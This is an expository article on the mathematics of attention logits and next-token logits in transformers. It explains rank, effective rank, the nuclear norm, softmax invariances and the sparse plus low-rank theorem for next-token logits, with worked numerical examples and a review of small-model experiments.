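# Low-rank and sparse structure in the attention logits of trained language models

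## Attention logits, next-token logits, and what low-rank and sparse mean

A transformer is the neural network design behind almost all large language models. It takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it computes two kinds of raw score, both called logits. An *attention logit* scores how much one token should draw on another token in the same text. A *next-token logit* scores one candidate token as the continuation of the text so far. The softmax function then converts scores of either kind into positive numbers that sum to one.

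Researchers have asked whether training leaves these scores low-rank (a few patterns combine to give the whole table), sparse (only a few entries matter), or the sum of a low-rank and a sparse part. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) prove the best-known theorem of this kind in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, deriving a sparse plus low-rank form for next-token logits only. Their proof treats the vector that summarises each context as a free variable, regardless of the network that produced it, so it does not involve attention heads.

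Attention logits therefore need a separate argument. A training corpus determines how often each token follows a given context, which gives the next-token logits a target. The corpus has no labels for which earlier token a head should use, and the training loss affects the attention logits only through the computations that come after them.

### From tokens to attention weights

An embedding table supplies a vector x_i of d_model numbers for token i. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head has two learned weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, and applies them to the current vectors to obtain a query for token i and a key for token j:

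q_i = W_Q x_i  and  k_j = W_K x_j

Queries and keys have d_h entries, far fewer than d_model. In the original transformer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, d_model was 512 and each of the eight heads had d_h = 64. The attention logit is a scaled dot product of the two vectors:

Z[i,j] = q_i·k_j / √d_h

Dividing by √d_h keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d_h. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d_h. With 64 dimensions, a typical dot product has magnitude around 8, and the division reduces it to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

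Softmax then works along each row of Z. For a text of n tokens,

A[i,j] = exp(Z[i,j]) / (exp(Z[i,1]) + … + exp(Z[i,n]))

The numbers A[i,j] are the attention weights of token i. A model that generates text from left to right also needs a causal mask, which sets Z[i,j] to minus infinity for every token j after i and so makes those weights exactly zero. Next the head multiplies each token's vector by a third matrix to get a value vector, averages the value vectors using the weights A[i,j], and passes the average through a fourth matrix into the residual stream of token i. The attention logits determine only which tokens information moves from, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this is separable from what information moves.

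Substituting the formulas for q_i and k_j gives the same logit in one step:

Z[i,j] = x_i·M·x_j / √d_h,  where M = W_Qᵀ W_K

The key-query matrix M depends only on the weights, while Z also depends on the text. Many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Z is still a table of dot products, but the matrix between x_i and x_j changes with the distance between the tokens, so M alone no longer gives every logit.

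### From the last layer to the next word

After the last layer, the vector at the final token of context j, written h_j, is all that the model uses to predict what follows. The unembedding matrix W has one row w_z for each word z of the vocabulary, and the next-token logit is

L[z,j] = w_z·h_j

Some models add a constant for each word, and *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) gives this version. Softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the logits of context j into the probabilities of the next word.

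| | Attention logit Z[i,j] | Next-token logit L[z,j] |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | two tokens of one text | a vocabulary word and a context |
| Softmax runs over | the tokens visible from token i | the whole vocabulary |
| Number of tables | one for each head and each text | one for the model, with a column per context |
| Target in the training data | none | the observed frequencies of next words |

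### Rank, effective rank and the nuclear norm

The simplest non-zero matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such patterns that add up to it. Singular value decomposition finds a particular set of them:

Z = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

The columns u_k are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the rows v_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and run from largest to smallest. When Z holds attention logits, u_k is a pattern over the tokens that attend, v_k is a pattern over the tokens that receive attention, and σ_k is the strength of the pairing. The squared size of Z, defined as the sum of its squared entries, equals the sum of its squared singular values, so component k accounts for σ_k² of the total.

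Measured matrices almost never have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers report an effective rank, which is the smallest number of components whose squared singular values add up to a stated share of the total, usually 90%. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 1 has rank 4. The squares are 100, 9, 1 and 1, and the first makes up 90.1% of their sum, so the effective rank is 1 at 90% and 2 at 95%.

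Other definitions give different values. The stable rank is the squared size divided by the largest squared singular value, which gives 1.11 here. The entropy effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each taken as a share of their total, which gives about 2.6. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, computed both for the attention weights (not the logits) of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on texts of 1,024 tokens. The median stable rank was 1.18 and the median entropy effective rank was 314. A matrix with one very large singular value and a long tail of small ones can have this combination of low stable rank and high entropy effective rank, so calling a matrix "low-rank" is not very informative without the definition.

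The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Theorists use it as a stand-in for rank, because rank changes in whole steps and is hard to minimise directly. For example, take two matrices whose squared singular values sum to 4. If one has a single non-zero singular value of 2 and the other has two of √2, their nuclear norms are 2 and about 2.83, so the lower-rank matrix has the smaller norm. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, compare this to using the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries as a stand-in for the number of non-zero entries.

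Neural networks bring in the nuclear norm through products of weight matrices. Write ‖A‖² for the squared size of A. Among all pairs of matrices A and B whose product is a given matrix P,

nuclear norm of P = least value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

For example, writing 6 as 6 × 1 gives a penalty of ½(36 + 1) = 18.5, while writing it as √6 × √6 gives a penalty of only 6. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a short proof of the general case. The nuclear norm of AB is at most ‖A‖ times ‖B‖, and a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so no factorisation has a penalty below the nuclear norm. The singular value decomposition of P reaches this minimum if each side gets √σ_k. Each factor then has a squared size of σ_1 + σ_2 + …, and half the sum of the two is the nuclear norm.

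A penalty on the squared sizes of two factors is therefore equivalent, at its minimum, to a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product. Zhao and colleagues apply this to the next-token logits, which are the product of W and the matrix of context vectors. The key-query matrix is also a product of two matrices, both of them weight matrices, so the same algebra applies if training reaches the balanced factorisation.

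### Why low rank by itself is no discovery

The queries of a text form a matrix Q with n rows and d_h columns, and the keys form a matrix K of the same shape. The table of attention logits is Z = QKᵀ/√d_h, and its rank is at most d_h because Q and K each have d_h columns. In GPT-2, d_h is 64, so the 1,024-by-1,024 table has rank at most 64. This limit holds for every text, even with random weights before training, and it also applies to the key-query matrix M.

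A head's rank is therefore a finding only if it is well below d_h. For comparison, a head with 64 equal singular values needs 58 components to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. An effective rank of 50 would mean that the head uses most of its available dimensions, while an effective rank of 5 would need an explanation.

The ceiling is a design choice. Some earlier forms of attention scored pairs with one full square matrix, as *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) recounts, and Vaswani and colleagues chose the narrow product because it takes less computation. But a narrow head cannot compute even the dot product x_i·x_j of two full vectors, and in the 2025 paper's tests, transformers failed at regression from examples in the prompt unless d_h was nearly as large as the input dimension.

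Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved a related limit on the attention weights. If d_h is at least the number of tokens in the text, and the token vectors are linearly independent, any table of positive weights can be produced by some choice of W_Q and W_K. If d_h is smaller, there are inputs and tables for which no choice works. They link this to a result on BERT-large, a 2018 text-reading model. Going from 8 heads to 32 at a fixed total width cut each head from 128 dimensions to 32, and the F1 score on the SQuAD question-answering test fell from 90.89 to 90.45, a small drop that is consistent with the theorem.

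A matrix of next-token logits also has a maximum rank, d_model, because each logit is a dot product of two vectors with d_model entries. d_model is 2,560 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model that *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) examines. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich and colleagues (2025) built a table of log-probabilities for continuations several tokens long and found that it was close to low-rank, which the limit on single-token logits does not imply.

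### Constants that softmax ignores

Adding a constant c to every logit in a row multiplies every exponential in that row by exp(c). This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the attention weights do not change. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (Sui, Zhang and Tang, 2026) shows that when all the logits are finite, these row constants are the only information softmax discards. Adding a positive constant to every logit in a column does change the weights, since it makes every other token attend more to that column's token. As with attention rows, adding a constant to all the next-token logits for one context leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged.

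Adding a constant to every logit in a row doesn't change attention, but it can distort measurements of rank. Suppose the logits in one row all lie near 100 and those in the next row near 200, with small differences inside each row. The row constants form a rank-one pattern that accounts for most of the sum of squared logits, so the effective rank comes out as 1. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) removes these constants by subtracting each row's mean before computing singular values. Lee gives an upper bound of d_h + 1 on the rank of the centred matrix, but the original bound of d_h still holds, because centring multiplies Z by a fixed matrix, which cannot raise its rank.

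### Three meanings of sparse

The word sparse covers three different properties, and a result about one of them seldom carries over to the others.

A table of logits is sparse if few of its entries differ from zero. The sparse part in the theorem of Zhao and colleagues fits this definition, because its entries are non-zero only where a word follows a context somewhere in the training data. The definition works less well for attention logits, because adding 5 to every logit in a row turns each zero into a 5 without changing the attention weights. A logit of zero also still gives a positive attention weight, since exp(0) is 1.

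Attention weights are sparse if most of them are close to zero, so that each token draws on only a few others. Unmasked weights are never exactly zero, because softmax gives them positive values. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, show sparse attention matrices from DistilBERT, a small trained language model, in which the position of the large weights changes with the input sentence.

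The third property concerns whether a few pairs of features account for most of a single logit. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input, such as being a plural noun. If x_i and x_j are each a sum of features, the logit between them is a sum over pairs of features. Whether a few pairs account for most of that sum depends on the features chosen. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Similarly, Sui and colleagues point out that multiplying the queries Q by any invertible matrix, and the keys K by its inverse transpose, leaves every logit unchanged. Any matrix also looks sparse in the basis of its own singular vectors, where only the diagonal entries remain, so sparsity in a basis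 is informative only when the basis comes from somewhere other than the matrix itself.

### Eight tokens on a circle

Low rank and sparsity are separate properties. A table with 20 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is sparse but has full rank, while a table with the same nonzero number in every cell has rank one but no zeros. Low-rank logits can still produce sparse attention weights, as a small example shows.

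Place eight tokens around a circle at steps of 45 degrees, and let the attention logit between two tokens be 20 times the cosine of the angle between them. A head with d_h = 2 can do this, with token i at angle θ_i having the vector (cos θ_i, sin θ_i), stretched to a length of about 5.3, as both its query and its key. Since

cos(θ_i − θ_j) = cos θ_i cos θ_j + sin θ_i sin θ_j,

the table of logits is a sum of two column-times-row patterns and has rank 2. It is not sparse in the sense of having few non-zero logits: 48 of its 64 entries differ from zero.

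Before softmax, each token has a logit of 20 with itself, 14.14 with each of its two neighbours, and 0 or less with the remaining five. The ratio exp(14.14)/exp(20) is 0.0029, so after softmax a token's weight on itself is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.0029), or 99.4%. Each neighbour receives 0.28%, and the other five together receive less than one part in a hundred million. The attention matrix is therefore almost the identity matrix. All eight of its singular values lie between 0.98 and 1, so it has full rank, and its effective rank at 90% is also 8. It would still have full rank with a causal mask, because a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal always does.

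The exponential raises the rank. *Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (2026) explains this by expanding exp(Z) into a series of entrywise powers, starting with a matrix of ones, then Z, then the squares of its entries. On the circle, the square of a cosine contains the cosine of the doubled angle, a pattern absent from Z. The third power adds the tripled angle and the fourth adds the quadrupled angle, at which point the patterns span all eight dimensions. The smallest case, in *SMYRF* (2020), has two tokens. Logits with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) have rank 1, but after softmax the rows are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.88, 0.12), and the rank is 2.

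The attention weights are concentrated because the logits are large. If the factor were 1 instead of 20, the logits would still have rank 2, but each token would put only 27% of its attention on itself. Concentration also depends on how closely the tokens are spaced, so sixteen tokens on the circle would need a factor of about 77 to keep the same logit gap between a token and its neighbours.

Sui and colleagues prove a general version with tokens on a grid. For a ten-by-ten grid in the plane, the logits have rank 2 after centring, yet each of the 100 tokens puts most of its attention on itself. Any matrix that approximates the attention weights to within a fixed tolerance must have rank 100. This again requires large logits, whose size, by one measure, grows with the square of the grid's side.

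Likhosherstov and colleagues prove that one fixed pair of matrices W_Q and W_K can, given suitable inputs, approximate any pattern in which each token attends to, and receives attention from, at most k tokens. This includes the pattern in which each token attends only to itself. The required d_h grows only as the logarithm of the text's length, and the result also holds under a causal mask. It does not conflict with the theorem of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, which concerns exact reproduction of arbitrary weights for a given input. The constants in the bound are large, however. For 1,024 tokens, with one attended token each and stray weights held below a tenth of the main one, the formula gives a d_h of more than 4,000, so the bound is useful for showing how slowly the required d_h grows with length.

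The singular values of the logits do not determine the rank of the attention weights. Li and Yao show this with two rank-one logit matrices that have the same singular values. One has a single large entry in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the other has all its entries equal. After softmax, the matrix with equal entries gives uniform attention, which has rank one. The other gives attention weights of rank two, because the first token attends almost wholly to itself while the rest attend uniformly.

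## The theorem that next-token logits split into a sparse and a low-rank part

Zhao and colleagues consider a model whose training loss has come as close as it can to its theoretical minimum. With several simplifying assumptions, they prove that the next-token logits of such a model take the form

L ≈ L_in + R·L_mm

The finite part L_in is a sparse matrix that records how often each word follows each context in the training data. The growing part is a fixed matrix L_mm multiplied by a number R, which increases without limit as the loss approaches its minimum. L_mm depends only on which words follow each context. It has the smallest nuclear norm of the candidate matrices, which is why we would expect it to have low rank. A matching split for the attention logits of a single layer would need a separate proof.

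### Training as classification of contexts

The same context can occur many times in a corpus with different next words. Zhao and colleagues group these repeats, so that training becomes a classification problem over m distinct contexts, each labelled with the frequencies of its next words. In one of their datasets, "Lily wants to try the" continues with "soup" half the time and with "game" and "movie" a quarter of the time each. The support set of this context is {soup, game, movie}, and every other word has frequency zero. For a vocabulary of V words, the labels form a table with V rows and m columns, and most entries are zero.

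Write p_j(z) for the frequency of word z after context j, and π_j for the share of training examples that have context j. If q_j(z) is the probability that the model gives to z, which is the softmax of column j of L, the training loss is

CE(L) = −Σ_j π_j Σ_z p_j(z) log q_j(z)

This cross-entropy loss cannot fall to zero when the same context is followed by different words in the training data, because no single prediction is right every time. Its lower limit is the entropy of the training data, which is the value of the formula when every q_j(z) equals p_j(z).

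Finite logits cannot reach this entropy floor, because it requires a probability of exactly zero for each word that never follows a context, and softmax gives every word a positive probability. The loss approaches the floor only as some differences between logits grow without limit.

### Why one part settles while the other grows

For two words z and z' in the support set of context j, softmax gives

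q_j(z) / q_j(z') = exp(L[z,j] − L[z',j])

The model therefore matches the observed frequencies only if

L[z,j] − L[z',j] = log(p_j(z) / p_j(z'))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the two words, a finite number determined by the counts, so differences between the logits of words that follow the context settle at fixed values. The matrix L_in contains only these differences. For each word in the support set, the entry in column j is the word's log frequency minus the mean log frequency over that set. The entries for all other words are zero. A context with a single next word has a column of zeros.

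For a word z in the support set and a word v outside it, the gap L[z,j] − L[v,j] has to grow without limit. The matrix R·L_mm produces such gaps as R grows if L_mm scores every word in the support set above every word outside it. L_mm must also give all the words in the support set equal scores. If it scored "soup" even 0.01 above "game", the difference would be 0.01·R, and for large enough R the model would almost never predict "game", which would contradict the counts. L_mm therefore depends only on the support sets, not on the frequencies.

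These requirements amount to two conditions for every context j:

L_mm[z,j] = L_mm[z',j] for z and z' in the support set

L_mm[z,j] − L_mm[v,j] ≥ 1 for z in the support set and v outside it

The 1 only sets a scale, since R can stretch the matrix. Many matrices satisfy both conditions, including the support table S, which has a 1 wherever a word follows a context and a 0 elsewhere. The remaining problem is to find which of these matrices training selects.

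The finite part has a precedent in word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec approximately factorises a table of log co-occurrence ratios, whose entries are minus infinity for pairs that never occur together. Zhao and colleagues also apply their own argument to word2vec, where a growing part accounts for these pairs.

### From fixed to free context vectors

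Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, solved a simpler version of this problem, in which the context vectors h_j stay fixed and training changes only the unembedding matrix W. The loss is then a convex function of W, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. Thrampoulidis proved that, under gradient descent with a small constant step size, one part of W converges to the finite matrix that reproduces the log-odds, while the other part grows without limit. The direction of the growing part converges to that of the smallest matrix, measured by the sum of its squared entries, whose logits satisfy the two conditions above.

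The proof assumes that suitable matrices W exist for the given context vectors. They exist whenever the vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, which is a very strong requirement for a real corpus. Thrampoulidis tested the result on synthetic data with 50 contexts, 60 dimensions and a vocabulary of ten words. In 10,000 steps, gradient descent, normalised gradient descent and Adam all moved towards the predicted direction, with Adam the fastest.

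Minimising the squared size of W does not favour low rank. The preference for low rank appears when training can also change the context vectors, which is the case that Zhao and colleagues study. They treat each h_j as a free variable, a simplification that researchers had previously used to study image classifiers under the name of the unconstrained features model. If the context vectors are the columns of a matrix H, the training problem is

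minimise CE(WH) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large entries, and λ sets its strength. Its least value for a given product L = WH is λ times the nuclear norm of L, so the problem has the same minimum as

minimise CE(L) + λ·(nuclear norm of L), over all L of rank at most d

where d is the number of entries in each context vector. If d is at least V, the rank limit excludes nothing, because L has only V rows. The problem is then convex in L.

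Zhao and colleagues follow the solution as λ shrinks towards zero, which is called the regularisation path. They prove that the loss approaches its entropy floor and that the differences between logits within each support set converge to those in L_in. The logits as a whole grow without limit, but L divided by its nuclear norm converges to L_mm divided by its own nuclear norm. Here L_mm is the max-margin solution in the nuclear norm, meaning the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that satisfies the two conditions.

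The proof compares matrices of roughly equal nuclear norm. The loss of L_in + R·L_mm exceeds the floor by at most a constant times exp(−R). Suppose the true solution kept pointing in a different direction as it grew. Since L_mm is the smallest matrix that meets the conditions, a matrix of the same size in that direction must violate one of them. If it gives different scores to two words in the same support set, the loss rises as R grows. If it scores a word outside the support set only 1 − δ below the words inside, the excess loss is at least a constant times exp(−(1 − δ)R), which is larger than exp(−R) by an ever-growing factor. In both cases the solution would eventually have a higher loss than L_in + R·L_mm, a contradiction.

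R grows slowly as λ shrinks. A small increase in R reduces the loss in proportion to exp(−R) and raises the penalty in proportion to λ. The two effects balance when R is about log(1/λ) plus a constant, so each tenfold cut in λ adds only about 2.3 to R. The theorem fixes the direction of the growing part, but the exact solution can also contain corrections that grow more slowly than R, so the formula for L is an approximation.

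### An example with three words

Let the vocabulary be *a*, *b* and *c*. After context 1, the next token is *a* three quarters of the time and *b* one quarter. After context 2, these frequencies are swapped, and after context 3, the next token is always *c*. Each cell of the following table lists the values for *a*, *b* and *c* in that order.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
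| Observed frequencies | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| L_in | 0.549, −0.549, 0 | −0.549, 0.549, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| L_mm | 1/3, 1/3, −2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, −2/3 | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 |
| Logits at R = 5 | 2.22, 1.12, −3.33 | 1.12, 2.22, −3.33 | −1.67, −1.67, 3.33 |
| Probabilities at R = 5 | 0.748, 0.249, 0.003 | 0.249, 0.748, 0.003 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 |

The log-odds of a against b in context 1 are log 3, or 1.099, and L_in splits this difference equally between the two words. In context 3 only one word is possible, so there are no log-odds to record.

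Every column of L_mm is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) or its negative, so L_mm has rank one. It is also the correct solution. The shortest column that meets the conditions for context 1 is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), as it is for context 2, and the shortest for context 3 is its negative. Each has squared length 2/3, so any matrix that meets all the conditions has a squared size of at least 2. The nuclear norm of a matrix is at least the square root of its squared size, and the two are equal for a matrix of rank one. The smallest possible nuclear norm is therefore √2, which L_mm reaches. No other matrix that meets the conditions does, because each shortest column is unique.

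At R = 5, the probabilities for context 1 are close to the observed 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If the three contexts are equally common, the loss is 0.381, compared with an entropy floor of 0.375. At R = 10, the probability of c after context 1 falls to about 2 in 100,000, while the ratio of a to b remains exactly 3 to 1.

Changing the frequencies affects only L_in. If a followed context 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and b in the remaining one, the entries ±0.549 in that column would become ±2.30. Adding a new continuation also changes L_mm. If c followed context 1 once in a million occurrences, all three words would be in the support set of context 1, and its column in L_mm would become zero. The rarity of c would appear in L_in as a log-odds of about 13.5 between a and c. The division between the two parts is therefore sensitive to very rare events, even when they hardly change the probabilities.

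In this example, the sum L_in + R·L_mm has rank two for every R above zero. Its singular values are √2·R, from L_mm, and log 3, from L_in. At R = 1, the larger one accounts for 62% of the sum of their squares, so the effective rank at 90% is 2. At R = 5, it accounts for 98%, so the effective rank is 1. The effective rank can therefore fall during training even though the exact rank does not, because the growing part comes to dominate the finite one.

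### Contexts with the same next words converge

Contexts 1 and 2 have the same support set and identical columns in L_mm. Their logits differ only in L_in, which stays the same size while the shared part grows. The cosine similarity between their logit columns is 0.05 at R = 1, 0.93 at R = 5 and 0.98 at R = 10.

The context vectors h_1 and h_2 also converge in direction, though more slowly. At the minimum of the ridge penalty, the singular values of W and H are the square roots of those of L. In the example, the cosine between h_1 and h_2 is then 0.62 at R = 5 and 0.95 at R = 50. The distance between them is 1.48 for every R, while the length of each rises from 1.70 at R = 5 to 4.91 at R = 50. Their directions become almost equal because the vectors grow longer, but the constant difference between them is enough to keep the two sets of predictions different.

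Zhao and colleagues prove this convergence for any two contexts with the same support set. If the columns of L_mm for two such contexts differed, swapping them would give another solution, because the swapped matrix would still satisfy the conditions and have the same nuclear norm. The average of the two matrices also satisfies the conditions, and its nuclear norm is no larger, so there is always a solution in which the two columns are equal. The convergence is called subspace collapse because the contexts coincide only in the growing part of the logits. They can still differ in the log-odds, which lie in an orthogonal subspace.

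This differs from neural collapse, first observed in image classifiers, where all examples with the same label converge to one vector. Contexts with several next words have no single label, and in the theorem they converge when their whole support sets match.

Contexts whose support sets partly overlap should become partly similar. Zhao and colleagues estimate the similarity of two contexts as the number of next words they share minus the product of their support set sizes divided by V. The corresponding estimate for two words rises with the number of contexts that both can follow. In one of their small trained models, the contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned vectors. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" also had vectors similar to each other, as did adjectives such as "clever" and "furry".

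### How low the rank is

The theorem identifies L_mm as a matrix of minimum nuclear norm. It does not give the rank, which can be high. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the low-rank nature of L_mm has only indirect support, through the nuclear norm that the problem minimises.

Because of subspace collapse, contexts with equal support sets can share a column, so some solution L_mm has a rank no higher than the number of distinct support sets. A corpus with many contexts but few distinct support sets must therefore have a low-rank growing part. When there are many distinct support sets, the rank depends on how they overlap. In either case, the rank is at most V − 1, because each column sums to zero.

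Computing L_mm exactly takes a lot of computation for large tables, so Zhao and colleagues often replace it with the centred support table, which is S with the mean of each column subtracted. This table satisfies the conditions, with every gap exactly equal to 1, and in the example above it is the same as L_mm. To check whether the two agree in another case, one can take the singular value decomposition of the centred table and replace every non-zero singular value with 1. If the result is negative wherever a word does not follow a context, the centred table is an exact solution. Some support tables fail this check, but in the failing case that Zhao and colleagues show, the computed solution still has much the same pattern as the centred table.

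Zhao and colleagues prove that the stand-in is exact for one symmetric family of data, in which every set of k words is the support set of one context. This family also shows that a minimum nuclear norm does not guarantee low rank. For a vocabulary of four words and k = 2, there are six contexts, one for each pair of words. L_mm has entries of 1/2 for the two words that follow a context and −1/2 for the other two. Its rank is 3, the highest possible for a matrix with four rows whose columns sum to zero, and its three singular values all equal √2. In general, L_mm for this family has V − 1 equal singular values, so no smaller number of components approximates it well. They describe the setting as too symmetric to resemble natural language.

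Language has categories, which should make support sets overlap more regularly. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) examined a small artificial dataset built on the template "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Its centred support table had rank 6, below the number of words. The leading singular direction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The example shows how categories can produce a few important directions, but the dataset was constructed from those categories, so it is weak evidence about the rank for ordinary text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also argue that training learns the directions with larger singular values first. Their derivation replaces the cross-entropy loss with squared error, for which exact formulas for the course of training already existed.

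The phrase "sparse plus low-rank" has an older meaning in language modelling. Starting in 2012, Hutchinson, Ostendorf and Fazel trained models with explicit penalties that produced a sparse part and a low-rank part. Their low-rank part represents frequent combinations of words, and their sparse part represents exceptions such as rare words. In the theorem, the sparse part instead holds the frequencies of all observed continuations, common and rare, and the only explicit penalty is the ridge term, which vanishes in the limit.

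### Tests on small models

Zhao and colleagues began with the simplified problem, training free word and context vectors on random synthetic data with 10 words, 10 dimensions and 95 contexts. Stochastic gradient descent with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.00001 brought the loss within about 0.0001 of its entropy lower bound of 1.04. The vectors grew longer throughout training, the differences within support sets stayed close to those in L_in, and the direction of the logits matched L_mm.

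They then trained transformers on three text datasets. TinyStories, the source of two of them, is a collection of short, simple stories.

| Data | Distinct contexts | Vocabulary | Transformer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sentences | 16 | 30 | 4 layers, d = 128 | computed L_mm and its stand-in |
| Simplified TinyStories | about 400 | 104 | 4 layers, d = 128 | computed L_mm and its stand-in |
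| 100 TinyStories | about 100,000 | 128 | 12 layers, d = 256 | stand-in only |

These experiments test whether the free-vector theory still describes the outcome when a transformer computes the context vectors from the text. The embedding dimension exceeded the vocabulary size in all three experiments. On the two smaller datasets, the loss came within about 0.0001 of the floor. The logits recovered the log-odds in L_in, and the similarities between word vectors and between context vectors moved towards the pattern that L_mm predicts. These patterns appeared early in training. The context vectors grew more slowly than in the free-vector model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before the unembedding matrix.

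Zhao and colleagues designed the simplified TinyStories data to contain many contexts with the same support set. They selected the most frequent five-word contexts, then replaced some of the words with synonyms to create new contexts with the same next words. The experiment is a fair test of whether such contexts converge, but it cannot measure how common they are in ordinary text.

The 100 unmodified stories are closer to ordinary text, but the evidence from them is less complete. Each context was six tokens long, and the transformer came within about 0.001 of the entropy floor of 0.311. The dataset was too large to compute L_mm, so Zhao and colleagues compared the vectors with the stand-in, using 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of tokens and contexts. The similarity increased again during training. For the visual comparison, they chose contexts with unusually large support sets, which make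 the pattern easier to see. They left out a similar picture of the word vectors because it had no noticeable structure.

Two further experiments show where the architecture begins to matter. A 20-layer network without attention, with about eight times as many parameters as the transformer, stayed about 0.01 above the floor on the simplified TinyStories. The similarities between its vectors matched the coarse pattern of the prediction but not the fine detail. In the other experiment, an 8-layer transformer learned to predict characters after contexts of 1 to 16 characters. Contexts that ended in the same characters had similar vectors even when their support sets differed, which the theory does not predict. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether this happened because the network was too small or because it was difficult to train.

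The experiments measured the loss, the growth of the vectors, the recovery of the log-odds and the similarity of patterns. The results support both the split into a finite and a growing part and the convergence of contexts with equal support sets. The experiments did not measure the effective rank of the trained logits, so they provide little evidence for low rank.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the embedding dimension d is at least V, the vocabulary size, although V − 1 is enough because the ridge penalty makes the columns of the solution sum to zero. A smaller d restricts the rank of L, and the problem is no longer convex. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the result could still hold if L_mm has a low enough rank, but they do not prove it. When they reduced d to 64 for the simplified TinyStories, which has a vocabulary of 104 words, the loss approached the floor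 more slowly, but the context vectors had a fairly similar pattern.

The theorem also describes only the limit in which the loss reaches its entropy floor. Before that point, L_in can make up a large share of the logits, and their direction may not be close to that of L_mm. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading language models do not reach this limit. Separate tests are needed to determine whether larger models come close enough for the pattern to appear.

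The model treats context vectors as free variables, so it leaves out everything a network might learn from similarities between inputs. Two contexts that differ by one synonym are as unrelated as two random ones, unless they share next words. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that this omission is by design, and that most long training contexts are unique, so each has a single next word. Nearly all of L_in is then zero, and L_mm represents little more than which word followed which context.

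The last assumption concerns the training algorithm. The theorem follows the minimum of a penalised loss as the penalty vanishes, known as the regularisation path, whereas actual training takes gradient steps from a random starting point. The two methods lead to the same direction in some convex problems, including the fixed-vector case that Thrampoulidis solved. With free context vectors, the loss is not convex in W and H, and Zhao and colleagues call the regularisation path a heuristic proxy for gradient descent. They leave open how far the result of gradient descent might depart from a sparse plus low-rank form, and whether Adam behaves differently. In a 2025 University of British Columbia thesis, *The implicit geometry of language*, Zhao proves that gradient descent on the free-vector model with a ridge penalty makes the vectors of contexts with identical support sets converge to a shared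 direction.

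## Whether large language models meet the theorem's conditions

Large language models do not exactly meet any of the conditions of Zhao and colleagues' theorem. Even a model that met them all would have logits of a different kind from those in the small experiments, because most long contexts in ordinary text are unique.

### Long contexts occur only once

The open Pythia research models read text in windows of 2,048 tokens and predict the next token at every position, so most predictions follow hundreds of earlier tokens. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Zachary Izzo points out that a string of 20 or more tokens is unlikely to occur twice in the training corpus, and that the few repeats mostly belong to longer duplicated passages. Only about 1% of the positions in a window (20 of 2,048) have a shorter context, and for almost all the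 others the corpus contains a single next token.

If every context has a single next word, the finite part L_in and the entropy floor are both zero. The growing part L_mm only has to score that word at least 1 above every other word.

Zhao and colleagues note that the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method for separating labelled examples, has the same constraint, with contexts as the examples and next words as their labels. The theorem therefore reduces to a result about one-label classification that uses the nuclear norm instead of the usual squared size.

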